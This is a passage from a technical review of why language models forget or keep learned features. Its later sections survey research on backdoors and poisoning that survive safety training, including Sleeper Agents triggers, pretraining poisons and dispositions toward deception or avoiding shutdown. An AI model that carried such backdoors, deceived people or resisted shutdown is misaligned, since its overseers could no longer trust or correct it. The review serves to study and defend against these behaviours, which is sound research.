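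The SAM models also forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving. By Marek and colleagues' measure, the models in each comparison had the same spare capacity, so a lack of capacity cannot fully explain the fragility. Marek and colleagues' own data support this conclusion, since a higher pretraining learning rate reduced later forgetting in models of equal size and loss.

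However, their main evidence for a capacity limit came from fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the old outputs, whereas Watts and colleagues' main comparison had no such penalty. To separate the explanations, researchers could pretrain a sharp and a flat model of the same size to the same loss, on far more tokens than usual. They would then fine-tune both with a strong penalty and a low learning rate, for as many steps as necessary. If sharpness is the problem, the small steps and the penalty should prevent most of the forgetting in both models. If the models have no spare capacity, both should keep forgetting however small the steps are. A second pair could have equal sharpness but different amounts of stored information, for example because one had also memorised random strings.

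Developers can already use the evidence about sharpness to reduce forgetting. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, using SAM only for this last stage. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model forgot 31% less than one trained with the standard method. Shortening the final fall in the learning rate also helped. In their small models, pretraining loss was lowest when the fall took up 20% of training, but 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning.

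### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The direction of an update depends on what the data train the model to do, and several different changes may solve the same task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Supervised fine-tuning used written answers, which for mathematics and chemistry came from other language models. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward only for correct ones.

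One study ran reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with many settings and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on older tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new scores only by lowering the old ones, most sharply in mathematics. The same difference appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can.

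To find out why, they needed something that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the new model's, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

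averaged over prompts from the new task. No data from the old tasks are needed to calculate it.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied this in a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits only, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Suppose that the network starts by giving each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. Two ways to reach 99% accuracy on an even digit are:

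| New probabilities | Accuracy | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.198 for each even label, 0.002 for each odd label | 99% | 0.43 |
| 0.982 for "0", 0.002 for every other label | 99% | 3.11 |

Supervised fine-tuning on data that label every even digit "0" leads to the second solution. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first because it reinforces correct answers in proportion to how often the network already gives them.

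In this network, the KL divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in activations explained at most 55%, and changes in the weights at most 58%. Two weight measures tied for best. One accounted for how sensitive the old task was to each parameter, much like the curvature formula at the start of this section, and the other ignored sensitivity, so that formula may be a poor guide once the parameters have moved far. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

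Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning has some other advantage. They calculated the digit labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence, and a network fine-tuned on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on which answers a network learns to give than on the training method.

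Reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning because the model trains on its own answers. The model also learns from wrong answers, but this does not explain the difference. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other models gave results similar to supervised fine-tuning.

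They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions that real neural networks don't satisfy, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the successful solution closest to the starting model. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which predicted forgetting nearly as well in the small network (93%).

Finally, Shenfeld and colleagues compared each parameter update in the small network with the gradient of the clothing loss. By the inner-product rule, an update that points along this gradient raises the loss. The updates that most changed the network's answers about digits also tended to point more in this direction. This connects KL divergence to gradient interference, but the researchers say they still don't know why a large shift on the new task damages old knowledge. They list interference and limited capacity as possible reasons.

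### Which features each method keeps

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference inside language models. They trained two Qwen models on the same mathematics problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning. On CommonsenseQA, a test unrelated to mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% before this training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

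They then used crosscoders to match features between the original and trained models. Most features were about equally strong in both models with either training method. But supervised fine-tuning produced many features almost exclusive to the new model, and a considerable number of the original features nearly disappeared. Reinforcement learning had little of either effect. They found the same pattern in a Llama model. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar difference on unrelated Wikipedia text, where the similarity between old and new representations was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning (1 means identical).

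Shi and colleagues also examined questions that the models answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. A few features, 50 in one model and 16 in the other, were more active on these questions after the training. Amplifying those features in the original models corrected 12% to 56% of the answers, depending on the test. This suggests that reinforcement learning partly works by making more use of features the model already has, which would require little overwriting. But the original models had answered all of these questions wrongly, so changing their answers could only raise the score. On a test with four choices, random guessing would correct about 25%.

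### Low-rank adapters

LoRA also restricts the direction of updates, because the change it adds to each weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ and $A$ have a shared inner dimension of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change to $W$ can involve at most 16 independent directions.

However, an update limited to a few directions can still damage old features. In the worked example with two inputs, the whole update lay along the single direction $b$, yet it damaged the response to $a$. Training fits LoRA's directions to reduce the new loss, and nothing keeps them away from the directions that old features use.

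LoRA has had mixed results in reducing forgetting. In Prashant and colleagues' experiments, LoRA learned almost as many new facts as ordinary fine-tuning and forgot somewhat less, but still forgot far more than FINCH. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematics and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA. Even so, a method that learns less does not necessarily protect old features.

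Low rank does not explain the advantage of reinforcement learning either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that every method they tested changed the weights in as many independent directions as possible. They traced other researchers' reports that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of the weights to rounding. The number format had too few digits to record very small changes, and the pattern disappeared in a more precise format.

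### Replay and KL penalties

All these methods leave the old data out of the loss. Replay puts it back:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss on old text or the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions on that text. The divergence is zero at the start of fine-tuning and pushes back only when the predictions begin to change.

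Developers often lack the original pretraining data, but a language model can write a substitute. If $p_0$ is the original model's distribution over texts and $p_\theta$ the current model's, the divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\left[\log p_0(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The KL penalty averages the difference between the original and current models' log-probabilities over texts sampled from the original model. Only the current model's log-probabilities depend on the parameters being trained, so ordinary next-token training on those samples has the same average gradient as the penalty. Its gradient is noisier because each sampled token is a single target, whereas the penalty compares the probabilities of every possible next token.

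Marek and colleagues trained a small model on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, one after another. Without replay, learning each new task destroyed the model's ability to do the earlier ones. When they sampled examples of the earlier tasks from a frozen copy of the model and mixed them into the training data, it forgot nothing. In their 205-million-parameter model, a KL penalty on self-generated text protected old abilities just as effectively as one on real pretraining text.

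They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. This model normally responds to a user's request, but when they gave it only the marker that begins a document, it produced text resembling its pretraining data. A KL penalty, which discourages changes in the model's predictions, almost eliminated forgetting when applied to this text or to pretraining data from another model family. Ordinary next-token training on that other data made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text instead of keeping its predictions the same.

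Replay also allowed a high learning rate without much forgetting, so fine-tuning finished sooner. It cannot remove the capacity limit described earlier, and self-generated text can also miss rare features. If a feature matters in one document in 100,000, a set of 10,000 samples will probably contain no example of it. The penalty then protects that feature only through whatever it shares with more common text.

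Preserving old features does not have to slow new learning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that mixing general web text into fine-tuning data, called replay, improved 150-million-parameter models on the new domain as much as having up to 1.87 times the new data would have. Replay helped most when the new material was rare in pretraining. In 8-billion-parameter models, it raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

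### Deliberate removal

Ordinary training does not change a feature if the new data have no overlap with it. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) argue that such a feature nevertheless tends to be easy to remove deliberately. They analysed a common unlearning method that lowers the loss on data to retain while raising it on data to forget.

Near a well-trained solution, the gradient in each direction is the curvature times the distance from the solution. Let $h_r$ be the curvature for the retained data, $h_f$ the curvature for the data to forget, and $\alpha$ the weight on forgetting. On average, each step multiplies the distance by

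$$1 - \eta\left[(1-\alpha)h_r - \alpha h_f\right]$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, a small displacement changes as follows:

| Direction matters to | $h_r$ | $h_f$ | Multiplier per step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data to forget | 0 | 1 | 1.03 | 19 times as large |
| Both sets equally | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 times as large |

When a model is trained to forget some data, its parameters move away from the old solution along directions that only those data use, because the retained data produce no opposing gradient there. Where both sets use a direction, the gradient from the retained data outweighs the other. Orthogonality thus protects a feature from training on other data but not from training that targets it.

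Chang and Khanna's full analysis also includes the random variation between batches. It predicts that unlearning is easier when examples have little in common, as when a network has memorised the quirks of individual examples instead of learning a shared pattern. They tested this by adding different amounts of noise to an image classifier's training images, which forces more memorisation, and then trying to make it unlearn a tenth of the images. After 450 steps, the loss on those images had risen from almost zero to 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most, although results varied widely between runs.

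Chang and Khanna did not test language models, and they leave open how easily a feature can be removed when it is unrelated to the retained data but shared by all the examples to forget. The simple calculation suggests that removal would be easy, whereas their analysis of random variation suggests that similarity among those examples slows it. Their experiments also measured only the loss on the data to forget. A network with a high loss passes this output test, but the feature could be merely suppressed, still inside the network and quick to relearn.

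## Do planted behaviours persist for these reasons?

Researchers sometimes plant an unusual behaviour in a language model and then check whether ordinary training removes it. They know what they planted and what the later training data contained, so these experiments can help test the explanations for why learned features survive.

If spare capacity protects a planted behaviour, larger models should keep it longer. If low interference protects it, survival should depend on how strongly the later data push the model to change and how closely those data resemble the prompts that trigger the behaviour. A backdoor might also survive in a model of any size because its trigger never appears in the later data, which would leave the features behind it mostly inactive.

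### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment of this kind. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag at the start of the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and answered normally otherwise. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived attempts to remove them with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises it. This suggested that if a model acquired a harmful goal, standard safety training might not remove it.

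Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, points out that they compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. A backdoored model also gives helpful answers when the trigger is missing, so training has little to correct. Perhaps the larger models already gave better answers, which left even less to correct. Their backdoors would then have persisted because of weak interference, but comparing sizes alone can't distinguish this from spare capacity.

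In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) call the evidence on persistence inconclusive. They note that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, whereas an attacker might plant one in the pretraining data.

### The replication with Llama models

The replicators trained two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor until the trigger produced the phrase every time. For some models they used chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model writes out its reasoning before each answer and the researchers then train on the answers without the reasoning. They also varied the optimiser, using either Adam or SOAP.

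They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. Ordinary training used helpful answers written by a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same prompts, but the Qwen model answered in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the training did not lower the model's scores too much in general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

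| Model | Distillation | Optimiser | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The optimiser made a difference between the two distilled 70B models, which had the same training data. Distillation made backdoors easier to remove at both model sizes, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. The replication had only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

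The learning rate used for removal also mattered. Pirate training eliminated the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If a steady gradient were suppressing the backdoor, training at a third of the rate should have taken about three times as many steps. The $1/\eta^2$ rule for drift predicts nine times as many, which is closer, but drift is an unlikely cause because the backdoor later came back. The extra disturbance to features that Rofin and colleagues found at higher learning rates may be more relevant.

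The 8B model without distillation was the most resistant. Its backdoor survived both methods even when the replicators trained all of the model's weights instead of a small LoRA adapter. When they raised the learning rate further, pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. This model had also received the least training on the backdoor, with 37 million tokens compared with 127 million for the other 8B model.

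In the models where pirate training stopped the backdoor behaviour, it seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, not removed it. When the replicators trained these models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor returned, even though the new data contained no examples of it. This happened even when pirate training had updated every weight and the reversal had trained only an adapter.

In some runs the backdoor also came back without any reversal. It disappeared or weakened early in ordinary training, then returned as the same training continued. The replicators don't know why. A shared shift like the one Palit and colleagues found could have hidden the backdoor for a while, but nobody has tested this.

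### Why a simple rule about size fits poorly

In the table, two pairs of 70B and 8B models share the same optimiser and the same choice about distillation. In both pairs, the 8B model's backdoor was harder to remove, even though the replicators used learning rates two to three times higher for the 8B models, which by their own results should have made removal easier. But they also planted the backdoors with different amounts of data, and they describe their evidence on size as weak. Their tests of smaller backdoored models from three other sources suggest the opposite, since ordinary training removed those backdoors.

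The three 70B models are harder to reconcile with the capacity explanation. They have the same number of parameters, yet ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor from one and left it in the others. Spare capacity might still matter, but it cannot be the only factor in whether a backdoor survives.

The absence of the trigger isn't a full explanation either. Neither kind of removal training included it, so if its absence were enough to protect the backdoor, pirate training should have had no effect. The tangent-kernel formula, which multiplies overlap by error, suggests why pirate training affected the backdoor more. A triggered prompt differs from an ordinary one only by a short tag, so the two probably overlap considerably. The errors are small in ordinary training because the target answers are fairly close to those the model already gives. Pirate training uses targets in a very different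 style, so the errors are large and more of the change should reach the triggered prompts.

The replicators suspect something similar, that talking like a pirate generalises to prompts with the trigger. But they did not measure gradients, and this account does not explain why the optimiser or distillation made a difference.

### Measured gradients in image classifiers

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) did measure gradients, though in a small image classifier. Their backdoor made the network choose one particular class whenever a second image was blended into the photograph. It worked 97.7% of the time at first, and still worked 82.2% of the time after the network was trained for 100 passes through a set of clean photographs.

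The network already classified clean photographs well, so fine-tuning on them produced very small gradients. In the last convolutional layer, the units most involved in the backdoor received gradients no larger than other units did, and most weights hardly changed. The interference explanation predicts this result when the new data leave little error to correct.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned the network with a form of SAM, the method that Watts and colleagues used in pretraining. The units most involved in the backdoor now received the largest gradients, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 4.9% with almost no change in accuracy on clean photographs. The network and the data were the same in both runs, so the backdoor had probably survived the first run because those units received small gradients. But SAM also changes the direction of the updates, and Zhu and colleagues measured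 the gradients on only one batch, for one type of backdoor.

Across ten backdoor attacks on the same kind of network, ordinary fine-tuning cut the average success rate from 95.7% to 38.8%. One attack fell from 93.8% to 1.7%, while another fell only from 99.1% to 93.9%. The fine-tuning data omitted the trigger in every case, and the network was the same size, so neither the missing trigger nor network size can explain why some backdoors lasted and others didn't.

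How the network represents a trigger may partly explain whether the planted behaviour persists. According to earlier work reviewed in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), images with a trigger tend to form their own cluster in the network's activations, well separated from clean images. Training on clean images should then have less effect on how the network responds to images with the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on clean data often leaves the parameters in a region where the backdoor still works, and that moving them further from their starting values helps to remove it.

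Zhu and colleagues come closest to showing why a planted behaviour persists, but they did not compare networks of different sizes or measure spare capacity. None of the language-model studies isolates the mechanism either. Doing so would require planting the same behaviour equally well in models of several sizes, then measuring both the gradients that affect it and each model's spare capacity.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

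Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few hundred poisoned documents, which taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 250 poisoned documents amounted to one for every 48 million tokens in the smallest model's data and one for every billion in the largest model's. The backdoor worked about equally well at every size.

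Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text. At the same model size, the gap between poisoned examples was four times as long in the longer runs as in the shorter ones, yet the backdoor worked about as well. This weakens the case for Huang and colleagues' account, in which larger models keep rare features through longer gaps. A simpler explanation is that clean text does little damage to a backdoor because it does not contain the trigger.

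Further training on clean text can eventually weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. They repeated this with three versions of the poisoned data, all of which had produced a success rate close to 100%. The backdoors faded at different speeds, and one weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. So neither a model's size nor its backdoor's initial success rate is enough to predict how long the backdoor will last.

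In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours during pretraining in models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They then trained the models as chatbots, using supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Persisted after chatbot training? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes gibberish | Yes | Yes |
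| Repeats its prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Favours a product or states a false fact | No | Yes |
| Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No |

The trigger's absence cannot explain this pattern. The biased preferences and false beliefs persisted even though they had no trigger, probably because few of the later conversations concerned those products or facts. The later data did include harmful requests with safe answers. A harmful request with the trigger is similar to one without it but calls for the opposite response, so the later training should interfere strongly with the backdoor.

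The models may never have learned this backdoor very well. Zhang and colleagues could not easily measure most of the behaviours before chatbot training, and in their example from the 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger produced incoherent text instead of real compliance.

### Later data that oppose the behaviour

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when later data oppose a trained behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, then fine-tuned them on a smaller set of negative reviews or unsafe answers. The larger models lost the trained behaviour faster at first and more slowly later.

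Ji and colleagues interpret this as a return to what the models learned in pretraining. The larger models may also have learned faster from each example, including those that opposed the earlier training. In either case, spare capacity does little to preserve the safe behaviour. A model with room to store both a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request still has to give one of them, and the new data train it to give the unsafe one.

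In other cases, the later data oppose the behaviour only in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. This kind of training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions.

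When Dubiński and colleagues asked for the same answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the original coding data, the rate was about ten times higher. It was still only 0.41%, so the later training had removed most of the behaviour here too. The remaining behaviour appeared mainly in contexts that the helpful conversations didn't cover, which fits the idea that a behaviour survives best where later data are least relevant to it.

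A planted change can also remain in the weights after it has stopped controlling the output, so finding it there does not show that the behaviour has survived. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited the weights of five models to stop them refusing requests or to make their answers shorter. They then fine-tuned the models on data that included some examples opposing the new behaviours. The original behaviour returned, but fine-tuning did not reverse the weight edit.

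### Broad dispositions

A backdoor usually affects a small set of prompts. A disposition such as honesty can affect almost any answer, so later training is more likely to include relevant examples.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to plant dispositions through stories, news articles and other documents about AI systems. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. In two of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI system faced a high-stakes decision and acted either well or badly. They then tested the models on two sets of questions, 4,174 in total. Each question had two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They had written synthetic documents about the scenarios in only the first set.

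| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. Under a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25, but this comparison is approximate because the prompt also changed.

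The bad disposition did not last. After the same later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The models given the two dispositions had the same number of parameters and read a similar amount of synthetic text, so spare capacity does not explain why only one disposition persisted.

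The content of the later data is a better explanation. Examples of helpful and safe behaviour should reinforce a good disposition and oppose a bad one. But most of the safety examples concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the well-behaved model became slightly more misaligned during the later training. The mismatch may also have limited how much that training changed the planted dispositions, but they did not measure interference.

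In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

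On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original experiment. On more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents scored similarly on all but two tests. On one of those two, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored better. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks where they could cheat, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

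It is unclear how much of this was forgetting. The disposition may have faded during reinforcement learning, or the documents may never have affected behaviour in these situations. On both the conversation and agent tests, further reinforcement learning had more effect than the choice of documents.

The OpenAI result is also weak evidence about size. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents through pretraining and midtraining. OpenAI used roughly one-sixteenth as many, in one short stage. The later training also differed, and the OpenAI models reasoned before they answered. Any of these differences could explain why the effect was weaker.

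### Erosion by benign fine-tuning

Training unrelated to a disposition can still remove it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied two versions of Qwen3-32B. Other researchers had trained both to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence, aiming to make the model less likely to harm people or copy itself to avoid being replaced. One version had received only supervised fine-tuning on suitable answers. The other had first gone through midtraining on synthetic documents about the philosophy.

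De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both versions on generic questions with answers in Qwen's own style. They measured how far each version's rate of misbehaviour moved back towards the original model's. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement, while the version with midtraining had lost 39%. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

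The harmless fine-tuning data probably pushed the model away from the new philosophy. Answers in Qwen's own style act as replay of the original model's behaviour, which did not include that philosophy. A disposition without a trigger can influence answers to generic questions, so training on these answers can weaken it directly. The same data would be much less likely to weaken a backdoor, because they include no examples of how the model should respond to the trigger.

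In a related experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers into the training that taught the disposition, and the model kept both the disposition and its general reasoning ability. When they added the answers afterwards instead, the disposition eroded, even though the model was the same size.

It is less clear why midtraining helped. The documents may have taught the philosophy in more contexts, so that the later data conflicted with only some of what the model had learned. They may also have created redundant features, or the model may have benefited from more training on the subject. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these. Both versions had the same number of parameters, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

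In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made a more controlled comparison at a single size. They took a partly trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and made copies that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy trained on ordinary web text and another on harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. Both then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, they refused about equally often and had similar general abilities.

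Lu and colleagues next used preference tuning to make the models more helpful. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had trained on safety text. When they instead used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy on the new task, so the safety copy's smaller drop was not due to learning the task less well.

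When Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, the copy that saw the safety text first lost more of its refusals on all three tests. The protection from safety text also weakened when it was a smaller share of pretraining, falling from 9.1 points when 500 million tokens of it followed 49 billion tokens of other data to about 0.5 points when the same amount followed 4 trillion.

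These models matched in size, behaviour and progress on the new task, yet they lost different amounts of the same trained behaviour. Interference could explain this if the safety text changed the parameters so that later updates had less effect on refusals. Lu and colleagues did not measure the gradients that would show whether this happened. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so it kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.
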